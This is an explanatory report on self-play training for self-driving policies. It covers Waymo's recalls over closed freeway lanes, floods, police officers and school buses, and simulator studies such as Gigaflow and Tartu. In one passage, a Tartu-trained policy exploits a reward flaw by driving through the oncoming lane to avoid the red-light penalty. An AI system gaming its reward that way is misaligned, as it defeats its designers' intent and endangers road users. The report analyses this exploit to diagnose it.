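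Varied training helps with conventions only when it includes the right partners. More self-play without new partners would not help the two runs on the narrow road, which already have perfect scores. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides the main remedies into methods that avoid arbitrary conventions and methods that train with a diverse population. Populations have a mixed record. Hu and colleagues found that their population did not produce good cross-play in Hanabi, and Carroll and colleagues' population agents had much the same trouble with people as the self-play agents did. In one of Gessler and colleagues' new kitchens, population training raised the cross-play score from −55 to 46, but the agents scored only 64 with themselves, compared with 154 for ordinary self-play.

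Larger batches of experience make it easier for a policy to learn while the others are changing, because each estimate is less noisy and less out of date. But stable training doesn't guarantee a robust policy. KataGo trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor and still lost to the ring-of-stones attack.

Neither remedy fixes an incomplete reward. More training makes the policy better at collecting the reward it has, including by means the designers would have forbidden had they thought of them. Adding a traffic officer to the simulator would not help by itself, because a car that ignored the officer and avoided a collision would still receive the full reward. Someone has to decide that obeying the officer matters and build that into the reward or another part of the system.

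## What unfamiliar situations have done to driverless cars on public roads

A situation can be new to a driving policy even if its developer could have foreseen it. For example, a simulator may contain no traffic officers, although its designers know that they exist. The designers also know about roadworks, floods and school buses, yet Waymo recalled its robotaxis over each of these between December 2025 and November 2026.

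An event is foreseeable if a competent team would list it after working through traffic law, ordinary driving experience and the fleet's own incidents. The team can then train and test for it, and if the car still fails, the preparation was missing or inadequate. An event that nobody would have listed is unforeseen in the strict sense, and to handle it the car needs some general way to notice trouble and respond cautiously.

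The most detailed public explanations come from the recall reports that manufacturers file with NHTSA. Waymo wrote the ones discussed here, so they give the company's account, not the regulator's findings. They describe what the car failed to recognise, or which goal it wrongly prioritised, but not how Waymo trained the software, so they can't link a failure to multi-agent training. They also don't show that Waymo's competitors would do better, since their smaller fleets encounter fewer rare situations.

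### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo reported at least 24 cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes in 2026. The first 13 led Waymo to recall 3,871 cars in June, which the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The other 11, which Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, led it to recall 4,488 cars in November.

| Dates in 2026 | Reported entries | Response |
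|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April (Phoenix) | 6 | temporary freeway restrictions; better awareness of closures |
| 18 May (San Francisco Bay Area) | 7 | freeway restrictions from 19 May; new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California ban, nationwide freeway pause, second recall |

The cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and between the cones marking a closed lane in the Bay Area. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, described his ride on Highway 101 in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). He said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and immediately sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting at the Waymo to stop. The Waymo eventually left the construction zone and took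 an exit into a residential neighbourhood. Slade and his fiancé feared for their lives. In a post that SFist (2026) quoted, he wrote that the car had reached highway speeds "through construction trucks".

Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Slade's account fits the second explanation. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him saying that the car "started freaking out" near the merge. Software that puts too much weight on avoiding merging traffic could steer into a gap between cones to get away from it. Either a badly weighted reward or priorities that an engineer wrote by hand could produce that behaviour, and the filing leaves both possibilities open.

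The June software recognized construction zones better, prioritized them over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and let remote staff help more once a car had entered one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

By October, Waymo's cars were again driving into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars, apparently a different group, that had entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans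 Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

Waymo then paused freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continues to test on freeways with trained people behind the wheel. On 30 November it still had no permanent fix and was keeping driverless cars off freeways as a temporary remedy.

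Waymo and the DMV describe these events differently. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the November entries to "unusual circumstances" and said they had caused no collisions or injuries. The company presents its recalls as a normal part of refining the technology as it expands. The DMV called the entries "recurring." Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the DMV concluded they had continued despite earlier corrective actions. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a failure can be rare per mile and still recur in a large fleet. Waymo's June filing doesn't give the number of closures its cars handled correctly, so the failure rate can't be calculated.

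But it is hard to call the closures unforeseen. Waymo described the Phoenix construction zones as "pre-planned" in its filing. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 that highway agencies already feed information about roadworks into data exchanges for vehicles. These feeds may miss a closure set up at short notice, and the arrangement of cones and merging traffic might be new. Still, by October Waymo had 13 incidents of its own to learn from.

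### Flooded roads

Floods also change the road, and Waymo's cars could respond poorly even when they detected the water. In April 2026, a robotaxi drove onto a submerged road in San Antonio and the water swept it into a creek, as Anderson (2026) recounts in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads, a car might detect a flooded lane that it possibly couldn't cross, and then "slow but not stop".

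As a temporary remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. All the affected cars had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA. In May, another robotaxi got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. When heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco in November, one Waymo stopped in the middle of a flooded road and another was stranded at an intersection. The company paused service until conditions improved.

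Flooding is an obvious hazard, and rain forecasts give some warning of it. The depth of the water is harder to judge, because a driver or a camera sees mainly the surface. A car that cannot tell whether a flooded lane is passable needs a rule for what to do, and slowing down but still driving into the water is a poor one.

### Officers who overrule the signals

California highway patrol cars sometimes weave across all lanes of a freeway with their lights on, holding traffic back while crews remove debris or clear an accident. This is called a traffic break, or rolling roadblock. Video that emerged on 6 November showed a Waymo trying to pass two patrol cars during a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The officers swerved in front of it to hold it back.

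Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that the incident reveals the larger difficulty that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California and found the first one confusing, but understood enough about police cars and flashing lights to slow down and stay behind the patrol car. Hogan doubts that the Waymo would have hit anything, given how well these cars avoid collisions. The danger would come if a car reached a stretch of road that workers believed was empty.

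Traffic breaks are routine in California, so Waymo could have prepared for one. The June software improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. As Waymo described it, that improvement wouldn't necessarily apply to patrol cars slowing traffic on an open freeway. The reason the car tried to pass them is not public.

Intersections pose a related problem when an officer's gestures replace the lights. Waymo's cars take some account of officers. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's report of a crash in Austin in May. The robotaxi stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear and then moved forward. It collided with another car that an officer had directed into the intersection. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. Waymo's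 report doesn't describe what the officers had signalled to the robotaxi, and such reports do not establish fault. It lists the crash as within the operational design domain, so the service's stated limits did not exclude an intersection under police control.

In another incident, in Los Angeles in January, a Waymo approaching a green light began to slow for a uniformed officer and was then in a collision with an SUV, according to Platform Aeronaut.

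Waymo's second November recall concerns these intersections. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which the car obeyed an officer, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. It is unclear from the published details whether this was the Austin crash. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

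An instruction to wait still applies when a lorry passes between the driver and the officer. The car's policy may have acted only on what was visible at that moment, so that it no longer had the instruction once the lorry blocked the view. The car may instead have kept a record of the officer but wrongly treated the instruction as expired. Blocked views are common at busy intersections, and a test could easily include one.

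In harder cases that Hogan raises, someone who isn't a police officer might wave a car through a red light, or an officer might send a robotaxi onto a freeway it is not allowed to use. These cases are foreseeable, but knowing about them does not settle which instruction the car should follow.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, and stay stopped until the signals end. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a robotaxi passed a stopped bus in Atlanta. NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that mileage, an event that happens once every million miles on average would happen about twice a week.

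Waymo traced its robotaxis' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a software release dated 20 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing for a recall of 3,067 cars. The software already had a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how it predicted the intentions of other road users. As a result, the software could wrongly classify a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past its extended stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

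School buses are easy to foresee on American roads, but Waymo evidently failed to foresee an interaction within its own software between an old courtesy feature and a new way of predicting behaviour. Of these cases, this one is the closest to a partner shift, because the car misjudged another road user's conduct. However, the robotaxi had changed, while the bus was behaving normally. A test with a stopped school bus before each release might have caught the problem.

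In the behaviour Waymo described, the car made its mistake after it had already stopped or begun to stop for the bus. Similarly, other cars had detected the floodwater or obeyed the officer. Better detection, such as an alarm for unfamiliar scenes, would therefore not necessarily have helped.

Waymo installed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company said it believed the changes had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But the Austin school district said in a letter quoted by Government Technology that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The letter described a robotaxi passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district eventually documented 19 violations.

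Violations continued after the fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix could still have lowered the rate of violations. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, while the period afterwards included most of a school year, which left more time for incidents. The total is concealed in NHTSA's published filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

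Some of the later incidents may have had other causes. In one Austin case in January 2026, for example, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) found that a remote worker had wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were not active. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without being cited. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents after it.

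## Testing a driving policy against traffic and places it did not train on

A simulator can supply the failure rates that are missing from reports of incidents on public roads. Researchers can send a policy through one junction a thousand times, change only the other drivers or only the road, and see what difference it makes. But the results depend heavily on how the simulated traffic behaves, so a policy that looks nearly perfect in one test may do badly in another that starts with the vehicles in the same positions.

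### Choosing the other drivers

The easiest test is self-play, in which the policy drives among copies of itself. Cornelisse and colleagues use it to check that training has converged and that the policy is consistent with itself. A policy that crashes in self-play isn't ready for harder tests. Avoiding every crash isn't enough, though, because the policy may still depend on a convention that no other driver follows.

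Cross-play exposes conventions that differ between training runs. Wang and colleagues found that their driving policies did almost as well in cross-play as in self-play, whereas performance in Hanabi collapsed. However, all their runs started from a policy that imitated human drivers, and training penalized departures from it, so the runs may have shared conventions from the outset. Cross-play also can't expose a convention that separate runs all learn but no human driver follows.

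Rule-based traffic can follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration to

a · (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²),

where a is its maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed it would like, s the gap to whatever is in front and s\* the gap it wants. Take a car doing 10 metres per second that would like to do 15 and wants a gap of 20 metres. With 40 metres free, it accelerates at about half its maximum. At 20 metres it brakes gently, and at 10 metres it brakes at more than three times a. Such drivers are forgiving, because they brake for anything that pushes in ahead of them. A policy that has learned to force its way into gaps will therefore do well here and may do worse among people. The formula also governs only speed, so a simulated driver on a fixed path can steer straight into a car beside it.

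In log replay, the traffic follows human conventions but can't react. If the tested car slows down where the original driver did not, the car behind drives into it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much it matters whether the surrounding traffic can react. They ran four driving systems through 656 pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair started from the same positions. In one, the traffic was replayed from a recording, and in the other, it followed its recorded path but braked when something blocked it.

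| Episodes ending in a collision | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tested car at fault | 113 | 139 |
| Tested car not at fault | 195 | 9 |

Almost all the collisions in which the tested car was not at fault disappeared once the other cars could brake. Under log replay, 98% of these were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. The rise in collisions in which the tested car was at fault could be due to chance. The four systems had learned from camera or lidar data, not by self-play, but the problem comes from the replay and would affect any policy.

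Results from reactive traffic are also uncertain, because Li and colleagues have not checked theirs against real driving. When they replaced it with a few IDM cars, about half of the episodes switched between collision and no collision, and one system's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The swap changed the traffic's density as well as its behaviour, but a collision rate still means little unless the developer also describes the traffic.

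### Who caused the collision

Researchers usually handle unavoidable collisions by counting only those that the tested car caused. Li and colleagues hold the tested car responsible unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. A computer can apply this rule to thousands of collisions without anyone reviewing them. But the rule excuses a car that stops on a freeway for no reason, and one that changes lanes into the path of a faster car and gets hit from behind.

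Counting only at-fault collisions can reverse a comparison between two policies. Cornelisse and colleagues tested a policy trained by pure self-play and a version that also learned from ten minutes of human driving. In log replay, the version with human data collided in 3.9% of scenes and was at fault in 1.4%, while the pure self-play version collided in 2.7% and was at fault in 2.1%. The version with human data collided more overall because other cars hit it about four times as often (2.5% of scenes against 0.6%). The extra collisions might have happened because replayed cars cannot brake, or because the policy drives in a way that would surprise real drivers behind it too. Log replay cannot distinguish between these explanations, but running the same scenes with reactive traffic would help.

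A policy can also lower its at-fault rate by driving very little. In *CounterPlay* (2026), a study of further training for self-play policies, a version trained only with a cautious driving style caused fewer collisions than one trained only with an aggressive style, but completed fewer trips. Evaluations should therefore report the total collision rate and the completion rate alongside the at-fault rate.

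### New maps and staged events

A policy's score on a new map should be compared with its score on the map it trained on. Wang and colleagues' Boston policy had a success rate of 56% in Boston and 42% in Singapore, a drop of 14 percentage points, so most of its failures in Singapore were probably not due to the change of city.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether driving on the left caused the drop. They mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right, as in Boston, and ran the same policy again. It succeeded in 44% of trials, so the side of the road accounted for very little of the drop. They attribute the rest to differences such as lane widths, junction layouts and traffic density.

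Some situations are too rare for any collection of ordinary scenes to contain enough of them, so engineers have to stage them. In one example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the car started close to the edge of the road. A network trained by self-play, which had practised such recoveries, slowed down and steered back to its lane, while the same type of network trained by imitation drifted off the road.

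One staged scene can show a behaviour but not how often it occurs. Staged tests also cover only the events that someone thought to include. Their great advantage is that engineers can repeat a scene with a single feature removed. If the policy behaves exactly as before, it was probably not using that feature.

### Gigaflow and 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

The strongest evidence that self-play can generalise comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in Gigaflow, a simulator that ran 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. It simulated 42 years of driving per hour. The full run took less than ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres in about 9,500 years of simulated driving.

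The simulator was this fast because it did not simulate cameras or other sensors. Each car received a list of numbers giving the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the lanes and road edges, and the state of the traffic lights. The researchers stretched, skewed and mirrored eight maps, with 136 kilometres of road in total, to make 128 variants for the simulated worlds.

One network controlled every road user, but each had its own size, from a pedestrian's footprint to a large van's, and its own reward weights. For example, the weight on collisions ranged from 0 to 3 and the weight on running a red light from 0 to 1. As a result, some drivers were careful, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. When the network controlled a driver, it received that driver's weights but not anyone else's, so it could not rely on an approaching car to stop.

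The researchers also impaired some of the drivers. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The learning algorithm ignored what these drivers did, so the policy learned to cope with bad driving without learning to imitate it. Traffic lights changed at random intervals, and some did not work at all.

Most driving is uneventful, and a trained policy learns almost nothing from uneventful moments. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded any moment whose advantage (how much better or worse an action turned out than expected) was less than 1% of the largest. This removed about 80% of the data and concentrated learning on unusual moments, but the policy still can't learn from scenes that never occur in training.

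They then ran the policy on three public benchmarks without further training. Researchers call this a zero-shot test.

| Benchmark | Other vehicles | Maps | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | rule-based, with staged events | training used altered versions | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | IDM | new | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM, on recorded human paths | new | 99.2 | 94.3 |

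A single policy beat all the earlier systems, each of which had been trained or designed for one benchmark. On nuPlan and Waymax, the maps were new and none of the other drivers was a copy of the policy, so it handled unfamiliar places and unfamiliar drivers at the same time. The abstract overstates the test when it says that the policy drove "amidst human drivers". The other vehicles started from recorded positions, but IDM then controlled their speed, and IDM drivers brake for a car that pushes in.

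Benchmarks also define good driving differently. Running a red light lowers the score nearly as much as a collision does in CARLA, but has no effect on it in nuPlan. The researchers devised the Waymax score themselves, using distance covered, collisions and departures from the road.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision on the two benchmarks built from recorded driving. Waymax had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. They attributed 55.6% of these to IDM cars behaving in ways the tested car could not avoid, such as swerving into it, and 41.7% to scenes that began mid-collision. They judged the other five, or 2.7%, to be avoidable and the policy's fault. nuPlan had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from replayed pedestrians walking into the car, and two from other vehicles running red lights.

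The developers were judging their own system, though they published videos of the collisions so that others could check their judgments. Separate evidence also suggests that the scorer counts some collisions that did not happen. It marked the recorded human drivers as colliding in 0.61% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow's policy.

Gigaflow's cars drove more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents in self-play, but under easier conditions than in training. The researchers removed the random disturbances to each car's movement, restored normal traffic lights, and set every driver to prioritise safety. The cars also made decisions 15 times a second instead of about three, and perceived other vehicles as slightly larger than they were, so they kept some extra distance.

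The figure from Waymax is much lower. Its 44,097 scenes last eight seconds each, or 98 hours in total, so the five avoidable collisions amount to about one every 20 hours. Counting all 187 collisions gives about one every half hour. The scenes include difficult merges and turns, and the recordings contain errors, so 20 hours is not an estimate for ordinary driving either. But quoting only 17.5 years as the policy's safety record leaves out a test with other drivers that produced a figure thousands of times lower.

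For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. Those drivers were among strangers, so the comparison does not show the policy is safer than a human.

### What happened when researchers in Tartu tried it

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, from the University of Tartu, describes a system similar to Gigaflow and explains in unusual detail why its policies performed much worse than Gigaflow's.

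The researchers used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, and a real map with 436 kilometres of lanes. They kept Gigaflow's random reward weights but made three changes that affected the results. Their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so they gave no penalty for failing to stop at either. Their pedestrians followed fixed paths and never reacted. Their networks had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of Gigaflow's total. They trained a Transformer on 57 years of simulated driving and a simpler network, called Deep Sets, on 630 years.

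The policies also had to cope with steering and acceleration that varied from car to car without warning. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes, driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA testing routes, share completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, driving score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
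| Waymax score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every violation. The Transformer completed 84% of its routes but scored 29, mainly because it broke traffic rules. It had 15 vehicle collisions and one pedestrian collision across all the CARLA tests, and did not crash much more often than Gigaflow.

Red lights were the largest problem. The researchers watched 110 violations and attributed about 84% to a difference between the training rules and CARLA's. In these cases, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red. This was legal in training, but CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane.

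The policy did this because of a flaw in the training reward. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car could avoid the penalty for crossing it on red by using the oncoming lane. At the settings used in the test, that penalty was 1 point, while the penalty for driving against the traffic was about 0.025 points for each tenth of a second. Half a second in the oncoming lane therefore lost the car about 0.13 points, and it reached its next waypoint, worth 0.25, without waiting for the light.

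Of the 117 stop-sign violations that the researchers watched, 62% involved no other vehicle that the car needed to respond to. In another 24%, the car yielded but stopped before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

Sometimes the car pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, and both braked and stayed stopped. The researchers conclude that their policies rely too heavily on others to cooperate. These stand-offs, along with stops in the middle of tight turns, left the car blocked in 17% of CARLA scenarios.

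The most revealing test used 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The same policy drove both cars, and there were no collisions. But the car on the main road gave way in 59% of scenes, although the side road had the stop line. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene, so the cars were coordinating by some other cue. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, and could collide with the policy's car on the side road because it might expect to go first too.

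The policy responded inconsistently to pedestrians. In 64 scenes with someone waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39%. When the pedestrian was already walking, the policy stopped in 14% of scenes, drove across in front of them in 15%, and passed behind them in 71%. Passing behind is safe if the pedestrian keeps walking, as every pedestrian in training did, but a real pedestrian might stop or turn back.

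Some lawful behaviour emerged without a specific reward for it. In 128 scenes where the car began in the wrong lane for its next turn, it moved to the correct lane in all but one, although before left turns it often waited until the last few seconds.

### Scale, reward or map

The Tartu researchers suggest more training, larger networks and a better reward. Gigaflow trained at a much larger scale. On a simulated highway with all lanes but one blocked, its policy still merged unreliably after the equivalent of 95 years of driving, but merged reliably after about 950. Both Tartu policies stopped learning before they reached 950 years.

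However, experience alone does not explain the results. The Deep Sets policy had 11 times as much experience as the Transformer and completed fewer routes, though their different network designs make this a loose comparison. Larger networks made little difference in the researchers' early experiments.

More training would not remove the gap beside the stop line, and might make the policy better at using it. It is unclear why Gigaflow's policy hardly ever ran a red light, since its reward for traffic lights was very similar, as far as the Tartu researchers can tell. The stop lines may be drawn differently on the two maps, but neither team tested this. Gigaflow's policy also obeyed CARLA's stop signs almost perfectly, and the Gigaflow paper is inconsistent about whether training penalised ignoring them.

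Gigaflow had an advantage in CARLA because it had trained on altered versions of the maps. The Tartu policies had not trained on those roads, which the researchers suspect is why the policies stalled in tight turns. Waymax allows a fairer comparison because its maps were new to both systems. The Transformer collided or left the road in about 3.6% of scenes there, compared with 0.8% for Gigaflow, so unfamiliar maps cannot fully explain the gap in performance.

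The reward and the scoring mismatch probably account for much of the large gap in CARLA, where breaking rules is heavily penalized. The smaller gap in Waymax more likely comes from scale or from the greater variety of Gigaflow's 128 training maps. Training the Tartu system on CARLA's maps for longer, with the stop lines extended across the road, would help separate these causes.

### Three kinds of traffic at one merge

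A smaller study shows how much a result can depend on the other drivers even when the road stays the same. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu (2026) trained nine cars at a highway on-ramp, where one car has to merge between the other eight.

They designed the rewards so that one function, Φ, captures every car's incentives. If car i alone changes its policy from θᵢ to θᵢ′, while the others keep theirs (θ₋ᵢ), its expected return Jᵢ changes by exactly as much as Φ:

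Jᵢ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = Φ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) − Φ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)

A game with this property is called a Markov potential game. The cars can all work to increase the same function instead of repeatedly adjusting to one another's changes, and under the theorem's assumptions they reach a Nash equilibrium. Yan and Liu prove that a driving game qualifies if each car's movement depends only on its own actions, and its reward combines terms about its own driving, such as speed and comfort, with penalties that each pair of cars shares equally.

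That guarantee applies to training and does not cover a driver who ignores the equilibrium, so Yan and Liu also tested the merging car in other traffic. They compared it with a car that had learned alone among IDM drivers. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Other vehicles | Trained together: collisions in 500 merges | Trained alone: collisions in 500 merges |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the equilibrium policy | 0 | 0 |
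| Follow IDM | 0 | 0 |
| Hold a constant speed | 15.4 | 15.6 |

Both policies look flawless with the first two kinds of traffic, but both collide in about 3% of merges among drivers who never react. Multi-agent training makes almost no difference to this rate, though it did produce smoother driving and larger gaps. Yan and Liu do not report who was at fault, so some of these collisions may have been unavoidable.

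They also ran 100 merges in traffic recorded on a Californian freeway. The policy trained with others had no collisions, and the one trained alone averaged 3.6 collisions. Recorded cars don't react to the merging car either, but a human driver had completed each of these merges, so every scene contained a workable gap.

### A test matrix

The table below combines these tests into a sequence for testing any driving policy, and fills it in for the three systems. The thresholds are illustrative, and a regulator would want stricter ones. For example, a policy with a true collision rate of about 0.6% could still complete 500 trials without a collision.

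| Test | Pass criterion | Gigaflow | Tartu Transformer | Merge policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, familiar map | no collisions in 500 trials | pass | too few trials (0 in 63) | pass |
| Cross-play, at least five training runs | no collisions in 500 trials | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Rule-based traffic, new map | no more failures than recorded humans get from the same scorer (0.93% in Waymax) | pass (0.84%) | fail (3.65%) | not tested |
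| Log replay | under 1% at-fault collisions, 98% of trips completed, and a person has reviewed all other collisions | not reported | not reported | no collisions, but only 100 trials |
| Unresponsive traffic | under 1% collisions, leaving out any that no manoeuvre could have avoided | not reported | not reported | 3.1% before leaving any out |
| Staged traffic rule | correct in 95% of trials, and behaviour changes when the cue is removed | not reported | fail (41% correct; one change in 63) | not tested |

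A policy should have to pass every row, and an empty cell should not count as a pass, because a good average can hide a complete failure in one row. The missing cross-play results matter particularly for Gigaflow and the Tartu policy, since a second training run would be the easiest way to get competent drivers that are not copies of the policy being tested.

Each rule in the last row needs a separate test. For the rule that an officer overrules a green light, engineers could stage five versions of one junction. In each, the car is waiting at the line when the light turns green.

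| Version | Correct response |
|---|---|
| No officer | go |
| Officer signals stop | wait |
| Officer stands in the same place without signalling | go |
| Officer signals stop, then a parked lorry hides the officer | wait |
| The same lorry, no officer | go |

A policy that waits for anyone standing near the road would pass the second version and fail the third. A policy that acts only on what it currently sees would fail either the fourth or the fifth. The Gigaflow policy could not pass all five, however long it trained. Its inputs describe a person's position, size and movement but not gestures, so it could not tell the second version from the third. It also has no memory, so once the lorry was in place, it could not tell the fourth version from the fifth.

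## Widening the range of situations and drivers in training

If a policy fails one of these tests, its developer can add environments to the simulator, or train the policy alongside a wider range of road users instead of copies of itself. The developer can also change the objective so that the policy keeps some human habits even where they do not affect the reward.

| Remedy | What changes in training | Shift it addresses | What the developer must supply |
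|---|---|---|---|
| Human-data penalty | the objective | partner | minutes or hours of recorded driving |
| Self-play on a new city's map | the roads | situation | the map, speed limits and traffic density, in advance |
| Randomised worlds | roads, obstacles, signals and road users | both | a generator for each kind of event |
| Rebuilt failures | scenes in which a driver had to take over | partner | at least one failure of each kind |

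### A penalty for abandoning human habits

Cornelisse and colleagues call their method spiced self-play, because it adds a pinch of human data to a large amount of simulated driving. They first train a network, the anchor, to imitate recorded drivers, and then freeze it. A second network learns by self-play from scratch, with a penalty whenever its action probabilities move away from the anchor's. If h(a | o) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a when the observation is o, the penalty for that observation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

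D(h ‖ π) = Σ h(a | o) · log( h(a | o) / π(a | o) ),

summed over the actions. Training then minimises

L(π) = L_PPO(π) + λ · (average of D(h ‖ π) over the observations the policy meets),

where L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss, which falls as the policy gets better at earning reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues set λ to 0.075.

Suppose that at a narrow gap the anchor yields with probability 0.8 and goes with probability 0.2. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. If it reverses the two probabilities, the divergence is 0.83, and if it goes 99% of the time, the divergence is 3.19. But a policy that gives 10% of its probability to something no human does, and splits the rest between yielding and going in the same ratio as the anchor, has a divergence of only 0.11. The penalty therefore does more to keep common human choices in the policy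 than to keep strange ones out.

Penalizing a policy for departing from an anchor model trained on recorded human driving is useful when two conventions earn the same reward. Even a small penalty can then steer training towards the convention people use, provided the recordings contain it. The anchor also assigns probabilities to actions in situations that no recorded driver encountered. In those situations, the penalty pulls the policy towards predictions that may be poor.

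### What thirty minutes of human driving bought

The recordings came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic scenes. The anchor learned only from the Waymo vehicle in each scene, which an expert drove, so 200 scenes provided 30 minutes of data. Cornelisse and colleagues then tested the finished policies in 10,000 new scenes among replayed recordings of human drivers.

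| Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

At-fault collisions fell by about two-thirds with the first 30 minutes of human data, and more data made no clear difference to them. The collisions also became milder. Without human data, 23% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 2% for the spiced policy.

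Imitation alone did much worse with so little data. The 30-minute anchor, driving by itself, completed only 37% of scenes without a collision or leaving the road. A stronger imitation system, trained on 52 days of recordings, was at fault in 1.6% of scenes, at least twice the rate of the spiced policies in the table. Most of the driving skill evidently came from self-play, and the human data influenced which of several competent ways of driving the policy learned.

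The method has drawbacks. The 30-minute policy left the road more than twice as often as the policy without human data, so the share of scenes completed with no collision and no departure hardly changed, at 96.8% against 96.7%. It also took longer to finish a scene, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8, although this is partly an improvement because the policy without human data drove much faster than people do.

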